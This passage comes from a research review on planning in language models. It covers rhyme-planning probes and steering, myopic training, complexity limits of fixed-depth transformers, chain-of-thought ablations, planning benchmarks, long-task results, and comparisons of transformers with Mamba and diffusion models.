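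Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line end made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When the researchers replaced the sound features there with those for a different rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

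They did find signs of planning over a few words. Some features for a rhyme word became active shortly before the word appeared, and boosting them in ordinary prose made the larger models write set phrases such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model tested, only about 10% of attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the word and had changed to fit it.

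*Where's the Plan?*, by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, examines where a model stores the rhyme. Their probes could predict the rhyming word from the model's internal state at the line break. To test whether the line break was special, they also probed the state at the first word of the second line. The line break's advantage grew with model size and was clear in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In ordinary web text, however, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

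Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on a line ending in "fear", saved its internal state at one position, and inserted that state into a run on the same line with "fright" as the last word instead. If the model relied on that position, its second line should now rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often this happened, with each figure based on 100 completions.

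| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, only the state at the rhyme word had an influence. Around layer 30, that influence fell and the influence of the line break rose. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme was just as readable at the line break, but the models used the information at the rhyme word when producing later words. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is too large to be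 due to chance.

### Why one study finds planning in every model

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning is universal. They averaged a model's internal states over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference while the model read a new first line. For example, they could push a model that had read a line ending in "brick" towards rhymes for "pain". Adding the difference at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

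The measurements therefore agree with those of Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2. The two groups disagree about what a change at the rhyme word means. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning because it alters a word that comes much later. But the change would have the same effect on a model that generated the line without planning and used "brick" only when producing the rhyme. Ma and Rui's definition of a "planning site" could also cover the rhyme word, but they describe the other models as conditioning on that word throughout, and single out Gemma-3 27B because its planning site moves to the line break. Neither version of the experiment alone shows whether the rhyme influenced the words in between.

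Maar and colleagues separately tested whether models plan for a rhyme while writing the line that leads to it. They deleted the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the model planned to rhyme with "brick" when it wrote "And stood for years, enduring every", that line should lead to "trick" more often than chance. All 23 models passed, and lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often.

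Part of this result could arise because the two lines share a subject. A first line ending in "night" is likely to be about darkness, so the second may end in "light" without any planning. Steering reduces this problem because the first line ends in a different rhyme from the one steered toward, but the added difference may carry some of the rhyming words' meaning as well as their sound.

Hanna and Ameisen's test was harder to pass. They kept the first line in the prompt and the steering switched on, so a model could still look up the new rhyme at the last moment, whichever second line it was completing. This would make any small advantage from a well-prepared line hard to detect. Qwen-3 models may therefore have a slight bias towards a rhyme as they write, enough to pass the other test but not this one.

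| Study | What it requires of a model | Models that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Changing the state at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line hints at the rhyme on its own | All 23 |
| Ma and Rui | For a planning site at the line break, changing the state there changes the rhyme | Gemma-3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Changing the rhyme features changes the rhyme and produces wording that suits it better | None clearly, among Qwen-3 models up to 14B |
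| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for one later word changes the next word and those after it, and removes the later word | Not Gemma-2-2B, on the carrot couplet |

A plan for a sound is also less specific than a plan for a word, such as Haiku's plan for "rabbit". When Maar and colleagues steered the models at the line break towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other, they could shift the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

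Even Gemma3 27B does not depend entirely on the line break to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the rhyme word, the model still rhymed well. Rhyming broke down only when they blocked attention to both. The second line contained the strongest hints of its rhyme when the model could attend to both.

Steering experiments outside poetry give stronger evidence of short-range planning. When models were steered from one answer to another, such as from "an eye" to "a heart", the article changed along with the noun in all 23 models. In a smaller test, Gemma3 27B had to say how many of seven keys were left after four were lost. Steering made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Just writing "is" into the prompt never made it answer "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. The answers to most questions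 in that test were much harder to change by steering.

### Storing for later, or useful later by accident

Even when early activity affects later words, training may not have produced it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

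Both are possible under next-token training because a transformer is trained on all positions at once. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as used at position $i$, the gradient that adjusts the network is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change what the network computes at position $i$ to reduce the loss at a later position $j$, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the $j > i$ terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it performed.

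They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. The model read a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current number $x$, but occasionally had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten. A small network can easily compute each sine as its number arrives, but has trouble computing ten at once. Ordinary training taught the model to store the sines even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time and each sine had about a 90% chance of never being used. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

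On real text, the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. But those models started from ordinary pretrained versions, so part of the gap may exist because behavior the larger ones had already learned was hard to train away.

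*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In its experiments, simple probes trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma 2's internal activity relied less on pre-cached features than on features that serve the current prediction. Much of the information about future tokens that probes find is therefore probably a by-product of predicting the next token.

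This is compatible with latent planning, which may or may not involve pre-caching. A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" helps predict the next token, "an", so even a myopic model could learn it. A representation of "rabbit" at Haiku's line break probably does little to predict the next token, "His", and becomes useful several words later, so it looks more like pre-caching. Either kind of planning would also have little effect on average loss if only a few tokens in a text depended on it.

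### What next-token training and size contribute

Next-token training does not rule out planning. It rewards a model for predicting "an" correctly, and the loss on later tokens can reward it for storing a rhyme in advance. Qwen-3 models with only pretraining were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-tuned versions, so this ability did not depend on post-training.

But training may reward planning only weakly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, because the network needs a suitable way to work back from the planned word in each kind of sentence, and that models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to lower their loss. Teacher forcing also limits the penalty for failing to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", training supplies "an" anyway, which makes the noun easy to predict. In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model would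 have to continue from the wrong article, as in the planning failures on star graphs, where one wrong first step ruined the answer. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on a model's own text. Instruction-tuned models did plan better in Maar and colleagues' rhyming tests and on the "is" or "are" task, and Gemma-2-2B's base version did worse on programming tasks that involved planning, but instruction tuning changes many things besides whose text the model learns from.

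Within a model family, planning varies with size. Larger Qwen-3 models choose "an" more reliably than smaller ones with the same basic design, and only the largest Gemma-3 model relies on the line break. All these models share the same training objective, so that objective alone cannot explain why a small model fails to plan.

Model size does not explain the differences between families. Gemma2 9B uses the line break, while Llama-3 70B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, does not. One possible explanation is that the Gemma tokenizers keep roughly 70% of the rhyming words in Maar and colleagues' tests as single tokens, compared with 51% for Llama and Qwen. But the tokenizer alone cannot explain the differences, because Gemma-3 12B does not use the line break even though it has the same tokenizer as Gemma-3 27B.

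## Does fixed computation per token limit planning?

A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming has to choose the noun before it writes the article, in a single pass through its layers. Every token gets the same number of layers, however hard it is to choose. If a good choice needs more successive steps than those layers can carry out, better data and a better training objective won't help. This limit would come from the architecture, unlike the learning failure on star graphs, where the network could represent a solution but training did not find it.

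### How many steps fit in one pass

Suppose a dealer rearranges five cups many times, and a model must work out the final order from a list of the moves. Each move acts on the result of the one before, so the natural method takes one step per move. In a transformer, each layer takes as input only what the layer below produced. A longer list gives every layer more input but doesn't add layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved,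 that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If they are right, no single transformer can track the cups through lists of every length in one pass. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and it doesn't rule out a deep model that handles every list up to some length.

A chain of thought adds steps because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every move, the next pass has only one move to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal prove how much a chain of $t(n)$ tokens adds for an input of $n$ tokens:

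$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with such a chain, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The tilde means that the bound omits logarithmic factors. A transformer can therefore reproduce $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing about $t$ tokens.

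| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Grows as $\log n$ | At most problems that need memory of about $\log n$ |
| Grows as $n$ | Any problem for a machine with finitely many states, such as the cups |
| Grows as $n^2$ | Whether one node of a directed graph leads to another |
| Grows as any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

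The results on what a chain makes possible assume a slightly idealized transformer, in which each head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

### Erasing the chain

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements. Models that wrote down every intermediate result solved lists of up to 128 moves without error. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of results with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

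Other models, which had to answer without a chain, could track about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. One layer can therefore process more than one move, but each network had a limit, which stayed about the same as the lists grew.

Some of the other failures must have a different cause. When the chain recorded only some of the intermediate results, the models did no better than guessing. But a four-layer model that can track 30 moves in one pass has ample depth to combine two or four moves between entries, so training seems to have missed a solution that the network could represent.

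The same caution applies to larger models. On lists of four moves that He and colleagues described in words, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with its chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% on lists of any length. But the models did just as badly without one on related problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and a network with dozens of layers should have enough depth to track four moves. The result therefore shows that these models rely heavily on their chains of thought, but not that limited depth is the cause.

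On school and competition mathematics, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered four open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but the shuffled text still included the sentence that states the answer. With only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024, accuracy was 33%, and 38% of those halves already contained the answer. The experiment therefore partly measures whether the model can copy a result it has already reached.

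Filler tokens are a useful control because they give the network more positions to compute with, but their content is fixed in advance, so they can't pass a result from one step to the next. By this reasoning, they help only on problems whose parts a network can solve in parallel.

### Finding a grandparent in one layer

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou presented a related limit as a root cause of hallucination. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people and the fathers of $n$ women, then asks for Ben's maternal grandfather. To answer, a model has to find Ben's mother, Ann, and then Ann's father.

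A single attention layer has to do both at once. Ben's name can direct attention to the fact about his mother, but nothing can yet direct attention to the fact about Ann's father, because the layer has not identified Ann. Whatever it gathers from the list of fathers must therefore be enough to answer for any of the $n$ women. That takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits. If the layer has $H$ heads, and each head passes on $d$ numbers and a normalizing total with $p$ bits each, it can gather only $H(d+1)p$ bits. Peng and colleagues prove that if this is too few, then averaged over all possible family trees and questions,

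$$P(\text{wrong}) \;\ge\; \frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}$$

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can gather about 66,000 bits. A list of 1,000 fathers needs about 10,000 bits, so the theorem does not limit the layer's accuracy. A list of 10,000 fathers needs about 133,000 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time.

A second layer removes this obstacle. The first layer can retrieve Ann, and the second can use her name to find her father, much as an induction head relies on an earlier head. Deep models therefore face a similar limit only with longer chains of relations. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a version of this in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), without relying on any unproved conjecture. They showed that, for any fixed $L$, an $L$-layer transformer can compose $L$ functions in one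 pass only if its width grows as a power of the input's length.

Real models can combine two facts in one pass. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The theorem doesn't apply to this example, because it covers only facts listed in the prompt, and these facts came from the model's parameters.

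The composition argument therefore explains only a narrow range of hallucinations. It doesn't apply to a birthday that the training data never recorded. It also seems a poor explanation for errors on the questions about pairs of scientists, which compare only two people rather than thousands. A network that cannot compute an answer can still output "I don't know", so the limit makes some failures unavoidable but doesn't force the network to give a confident false answer.

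### Computing ahead before choosing a token

If the number of steps per token were the main obstacle to planning, giving a model more steps before it chooses a token should help. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this without writing out any tokens in *Thinking into the Future*. At a chosen point, their model feeds its own internal state back in as if it were the next token, and repeats this up to 70 times. They trained each of these states to predict the corresponding token of the real answer. Later states can revise earlier ones before the model chooses a visible token.

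Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four tasks, including mini Sudoku on a 4×4 grid and ProsQA, where the model must identify which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a starting node. The "pause" models received the same number of extra tokens as the models they were compared with, but theirs were fixed filler.

| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
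|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Full Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The maze result is weak. The test set had about 200 mazes, so the gain over next-token training amounts to roughly six more solved.

Another comparison suggests that a lack of steps is not the main obstacle in Sudoku. Ordinary transformers with 32 layers reached only 80% on the mini puzzles, barely better than those with two. Lookahead reached 89% with about the same amount of computation, using 15 passes through a two-layer network. The 32-layer network had enough successive steps but did not learn to use them from 1,800 training puzzles. Extra passes helped somewhat even without the intermediate targets, so the benefit seems to come partly from reusing the same layers and partly from training the model on later parts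 of the answer.

The method has so far improved pretrained models only slightly. On school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from 38% to 39% at best, and that of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 46.3% to 47%. The Qwen model's Sudoku accuracy stayed at about 11%. Noci and colleagues trained each of these larger models only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They suggest that pretrained models may already have learned some lookahead.

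### Disputes over planning tests

Other researchers have inferred limits from what models get wrong. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues broke tasks such as multiplication and logic puzzles into graphs of elementary steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but almost never succeeded with longer numbers, and its accuracy fell as the graphs became deeper. Models trained on worked solutions did very well on problems of the sizes they had trained on but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of computation they had seen before instead of learning the general procedure.

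Accuracy falls on deeper graphs, as a limit on successive steps predicts. But LeCun's formula predicts the same fall for a model that has enough steps and occasionally makes an error. Models failed on larger sizes even when they wrote out their work. Since a chain of thought gives them extra steps, this failure points to what they learned rather than a shortage of steps.

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests planning more directly. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems and almost none when the actions and objects had misleading names. In September 2024, the same group reported that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. When ordinary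 problems required at least 20 moves, it solved only about 24%.

Renaming a block doesn't change the number of steps in a plan, so a limit on computation cannot explain that part of the drop. That part fits better with Kambhampati's view that models rely heavily on familiar wording. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that misleading names still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but less than in earlier studies. GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, an established planning program.

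The most public dispute concerned *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Accuracy on it still collapsed when the models were given the algorithm for solving it.

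Alex Lawsen replied within days in a short paper that listed Claude Opus as a co-author, and that he later described as a joke. He made three objections:

- The shortest solution for $N$ disks has $2^N - 1$ moves, so a complete list can exceed the models' output limit.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the test counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.
- Models could write a correct program for 15 disks when he asked for one instead of the moves.

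The objection about output length holds for the largest puzzles but not for the smaller ones on which models already failed. At ten tokens per move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take over 300,000 tokens, but a ten-disk one would take only about 10,000. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the first two objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. But on river-crossing puzzles that did have solutions, they easily handled more than 100 pairs of travellers.

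Writing a program shows that a model knows the procedure, but the computer carries it out. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Zhao Song, Song Yue and Jiahao Zhang, 2025) found that reasoning models with a Python interpreter and an external scratchpad outperformed ordinary models at every level of difficulty. A researcher studying what the network can do alone has reason to forbid the interpreter, but a user who wants the puzzle solved does not.

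The Tower of Hanoi is also a doubtful test of planning, because anyone who knows the algorithm can choose each move without looking far ahead. Eight disks take 255 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete the list only about 8% of the time. These accumulated errors would explain much of the collapse and why supplying the algorithm didn't help, but not why the chains became shorter.

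### Long tasks in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests planning in unfamiliar turn-based games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal before it can plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan.

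ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and the model scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort. The second setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the score rose to 98.6%. At medium effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. The network was the same in both setups, so a model's ability to plan over many moves depends heavily on whether it can build on its earlier reasoning. However, the second setup also condensed long conversations, which may account for part of the gain.

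The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

Work inside AI companies is less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

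| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the increase may not be due to better models alone. The October figures still show how success varies with task length. If agents had a constant risk of failure per hour, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual figure was 35%, perhaps because agents repair some of their errors or because the average mixes kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

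Models do better on benchmarks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take people. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

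Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that company data show much shorter tasks. He extrapolated METR's measure to estimate that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes. The gap depends partly on the 80% threshold. In OpenAI's data, success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent can fall below 80% on quite short tasks and still complete a third of those that take most of a day.

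Work that calls for judgment remains harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included more open-ended tasks for their November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI systems in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

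### Which claims about planning survive?

The unqualified claim that language models cannot plan is no longer tenable. A system that works out the rules of a new game and finishes it in fewer moves than most people is planning by any ordinary definition, even if it plans by writing. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models, though he expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

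Those problems are real, but fixed computation per token is an unlikely cause. An agent that works for hours writes many tokens, and each one adds another forward pass through the model. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, which is at least as good an explanation for why models do worse on tasks that need judgment.

A transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately cannot solve every instance of certain step-by-step problems, assuming the standard conjecture holds. This limit matters most when a model has to commit to an output before it can reason in writing, as with the first word of an answer or the first node of a star graph. But the experiments on Sudoku and on shortened chains suggest that models often fail well before they reach the limit of their depth. To find out where that limit matters in a current model, experimenters would need to forbid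 chain of thought and vary the number of steps a problem requires, while keeping its wording and length the same.

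## What changes when the architecture is swapped and the data are kept?

For each of the five candidate causes, the table lists what should happen when only that factor changes, assuming that explanation is right.

| Factor changed | Hallucination | Repetition | Limited planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, e.g. replacing attention with a running state | Models pick up fewer errors from supplied text, but recall rare facts no better | Fewer loops, if attention heads that copy sustain them | Better planning, if each token gets more successive steps |
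| Objective, e.g. learning to fill in text in any order | Models recall known facts from new directions, but not facts missing from the data | Fewer loops, if next-token training favours them | Models learn plans that teacher forcing makes hard to find |
| Post-training, e.g. penalizing errors | More abstention and fewer falsehoods | Fewer loops, if the training penalizes them | More planning in writing, with less change in latent planning |
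| Data, e.g. repeating facts more and phrases less | Fewer falsehoods about rare facts | Fewer loops | Better planning, if examples vary in difficulty |
| Decoding, e.g. sampling instead of greedy choice | Little change for facts the model never learned | Far fewer loops | Better plans, if the model can choose what to settle first |

The first two rows are the hardest to test because researchers who try a new architecture usually train it on new data too, and those who try a new objective often change the architecture as well.

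### Replacing attention with a running state

In the first of their two studies, Sadi and colleagues compared five pairs of models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each pair had a Pythia transformer and a Mamba state-space model. All ten models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, with the same tokenizer.

On 200 SimpleQA questions, each model in the largest pair got 3 right, and both made factual errors on the same 182. This fits the prediction that removing attention doesn't help with rare facts, although scores this low would make a difference hard to detect. On 111 better-known facts, such as national capitals, Mamba got more right than Pythia in every pair, by 97 to 27 near a billion parameters and by 103 to 95 at 2.8 billion. Part of that gap may come from the question format, since the 1-billion-parameter Pythia also got fewer of these facts right than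 a Pythia less than half its size.

The researchers then placed a false version of each fact, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among unrelated true statements such as "Cows produce milk". The false line came first, in the middle or last in a text of 9 or 31 lines, which made 666 questions per model.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated it | Pythia, facts both knew, 31 lines | Mamba, facts both knew, 31 lines |
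|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 92% | 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 94% | 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 97% | 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 95% | 75% |

The table omits the smallest pair, which often could not read the planted line. When the larger Mamba models did not repeat the falsehood, they mostly gave the true answer. The last two columns show that greater factual knowledge alone does not explain why these models avoided repeating the falsehood.

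Another control tested whether the model could read planted statements by using true ones about facts it had not learned. Mamba passed on 14 of 14 at 790 million parameters and 7 of 8 at 2.8 billion. It passed on only 43 of 57 at 370 million and 4 of 6 at 1.4 billion, so the control is weakest for the two pairs with the widest gaps. The gap follows no trend with size, ranging from 13 percentage points at 2.8 billion parameters to 69 at 1.4 billion, so something besides the type of architecture must affect how far a given Mamba model resists.

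Mamba has to compress the whole text into a running state of fixed size, so it may resist the falsehood partly by forgetting it. At 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba repeated the falsehood 94% of the time in 9-line texts and 76% of the time in 31-line texts, while Pythia's rate hardly changed. In a pilot with familiar facts and 9-line texts, the largest Mamba and Pythia models both followed the planted line every time. Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation, though, because in the longer texts the Mamba models repeated 35% of false claims about who wrote a book and 67% of those about capitals. A strongly memorized association also seems to help them resist.

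Whether Pythia's answers were errors depends on how an error is defined. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text. By that standard, "Sydney" is faithful to the text although it is false, and "Canberra" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the text, even though it is true. Swapping the architecture changed how much the models relied on the text rather than on memory. If the planted line had corrected an outdated fact, Mamba's reliance on memory would have made it less accurate.

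### A repetition test on one corpus

Vera Zúñiga's two-token test allows a similar comparison for repetition. At each step, the test shows a model only the last two tokens. He ran it on 17 public models, starting each from 96 random pairs of tokens. Some sequences eventually repeated a single token forever, such as a line break. He called a model a funnel if at least 30% of its sequences did this and at least 30% ended at the same token. Eight of the models, from seven families and five training corpora, were funnels.

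Four of the smaller models had all learned from the Pile:

| Model | Design | Sequences ending in one endlessly repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160M | Transformer | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | Transformer | 5.2% |
| RWKV, 169M | Recurrent | 0% |
| Mamba, 130M | State-space | 0% |

GPT-Neo is a transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia, but its result resembled those of the models that are not transformers, so attention alone does not explain the difference. The split also held at other sizes. GPT-Neo stayed below 4% at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, while every Pythia from 70 million to a billion was above 36%. The corpus, the size and the presence of attention together therefore do not determine the result. The families also differ in their training schedules, the order of their data and other choices, any of which could be responsible.

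The models were more alike in which token their sequences reached than in whether they then repeated it. The line break was the most common endpoint for every Pythia model and for the two larger GPT-Neo models, but GPT-Neo rarely followed it with another line break. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines which token the sequences reach, and something in the trained network determines whether that token repeats.

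He also compared two versions of Pythia-410M, one of them trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The results were 45.8% and 42.7%. This is weak evidence that duplicates don't matter, because the model with the deduplicated data trained for as long on a smaller corpus and so was trained on much of it twice.

When Vera Zúñiga gave the models the last 16 tokens instead of two, the share fell to zero in four of six models, and a nine-token prompt could turn a funnel into a non-funnel or the reverse. He has not checked whether funnels loop more in normal text, so his results do not contradict the experiments in which more repetitive training data produced more repetitive output.

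### Separating order from architecture

Masked diffusion models change the objective. During training, a random share $t$ of the tokens in a text is blank, and the network predicts the missing ones from those that remain:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{blank}} -\log P_\theta\big(x_i \mid x^{(t)}\big)\right]$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the text with its blanks, and dividing by $t$ compensates for there being fewer blanks when $t$ is low. The model generates text by starting from a row of blanks and filling in a few at a time.

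A masked diffusion language model can fill in tokens in any order, but the plain version can't change a token once it has filled it in. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that the model never learns to revise because its training never turns a filled position back into a blank. Versions that can blank out a token again can correct an early mistake once they have more context.

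Most diffusion models also use two-way attention, and Xue and colleagues tested its effect separately from that of order. A GPT-style network learned even a single fixed random order more slowly than left to right, so the difficulty of random orders does not come only from having to learn many of them. When the researchers kept the any-order objective and varied the attention, networks with two-way attention predicted text better than GPT-style ones. This advantage disappeared when they averaged the GPT-style network's predictions over several arrangements of the same context. Order and attention therefore each affect prediction, but these models had at most 350 million parameters, and the experiments did not measure hallucination, loops or planning.

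### Sudoku in a better order

Puzzles are a natural test for any-order models, because some cells are easy from the start and others become easy only after their neighbours are filled. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion and left-to-right models on the same Sudokus and Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. The hard test Sudokus required solving methods that the training puzzles did not.

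| Model and order of filling | Sudoku | Hard Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model, no help with the order | 9.7% | not reported | 80.3% |
| Left-to-right model, taught a solving order | 87.2% | 32.6% | 91.2% |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9% | 3.6% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion, most probable value first | 18.5% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion, widest margin first | 89.5% | 49.9% | 98.3% |

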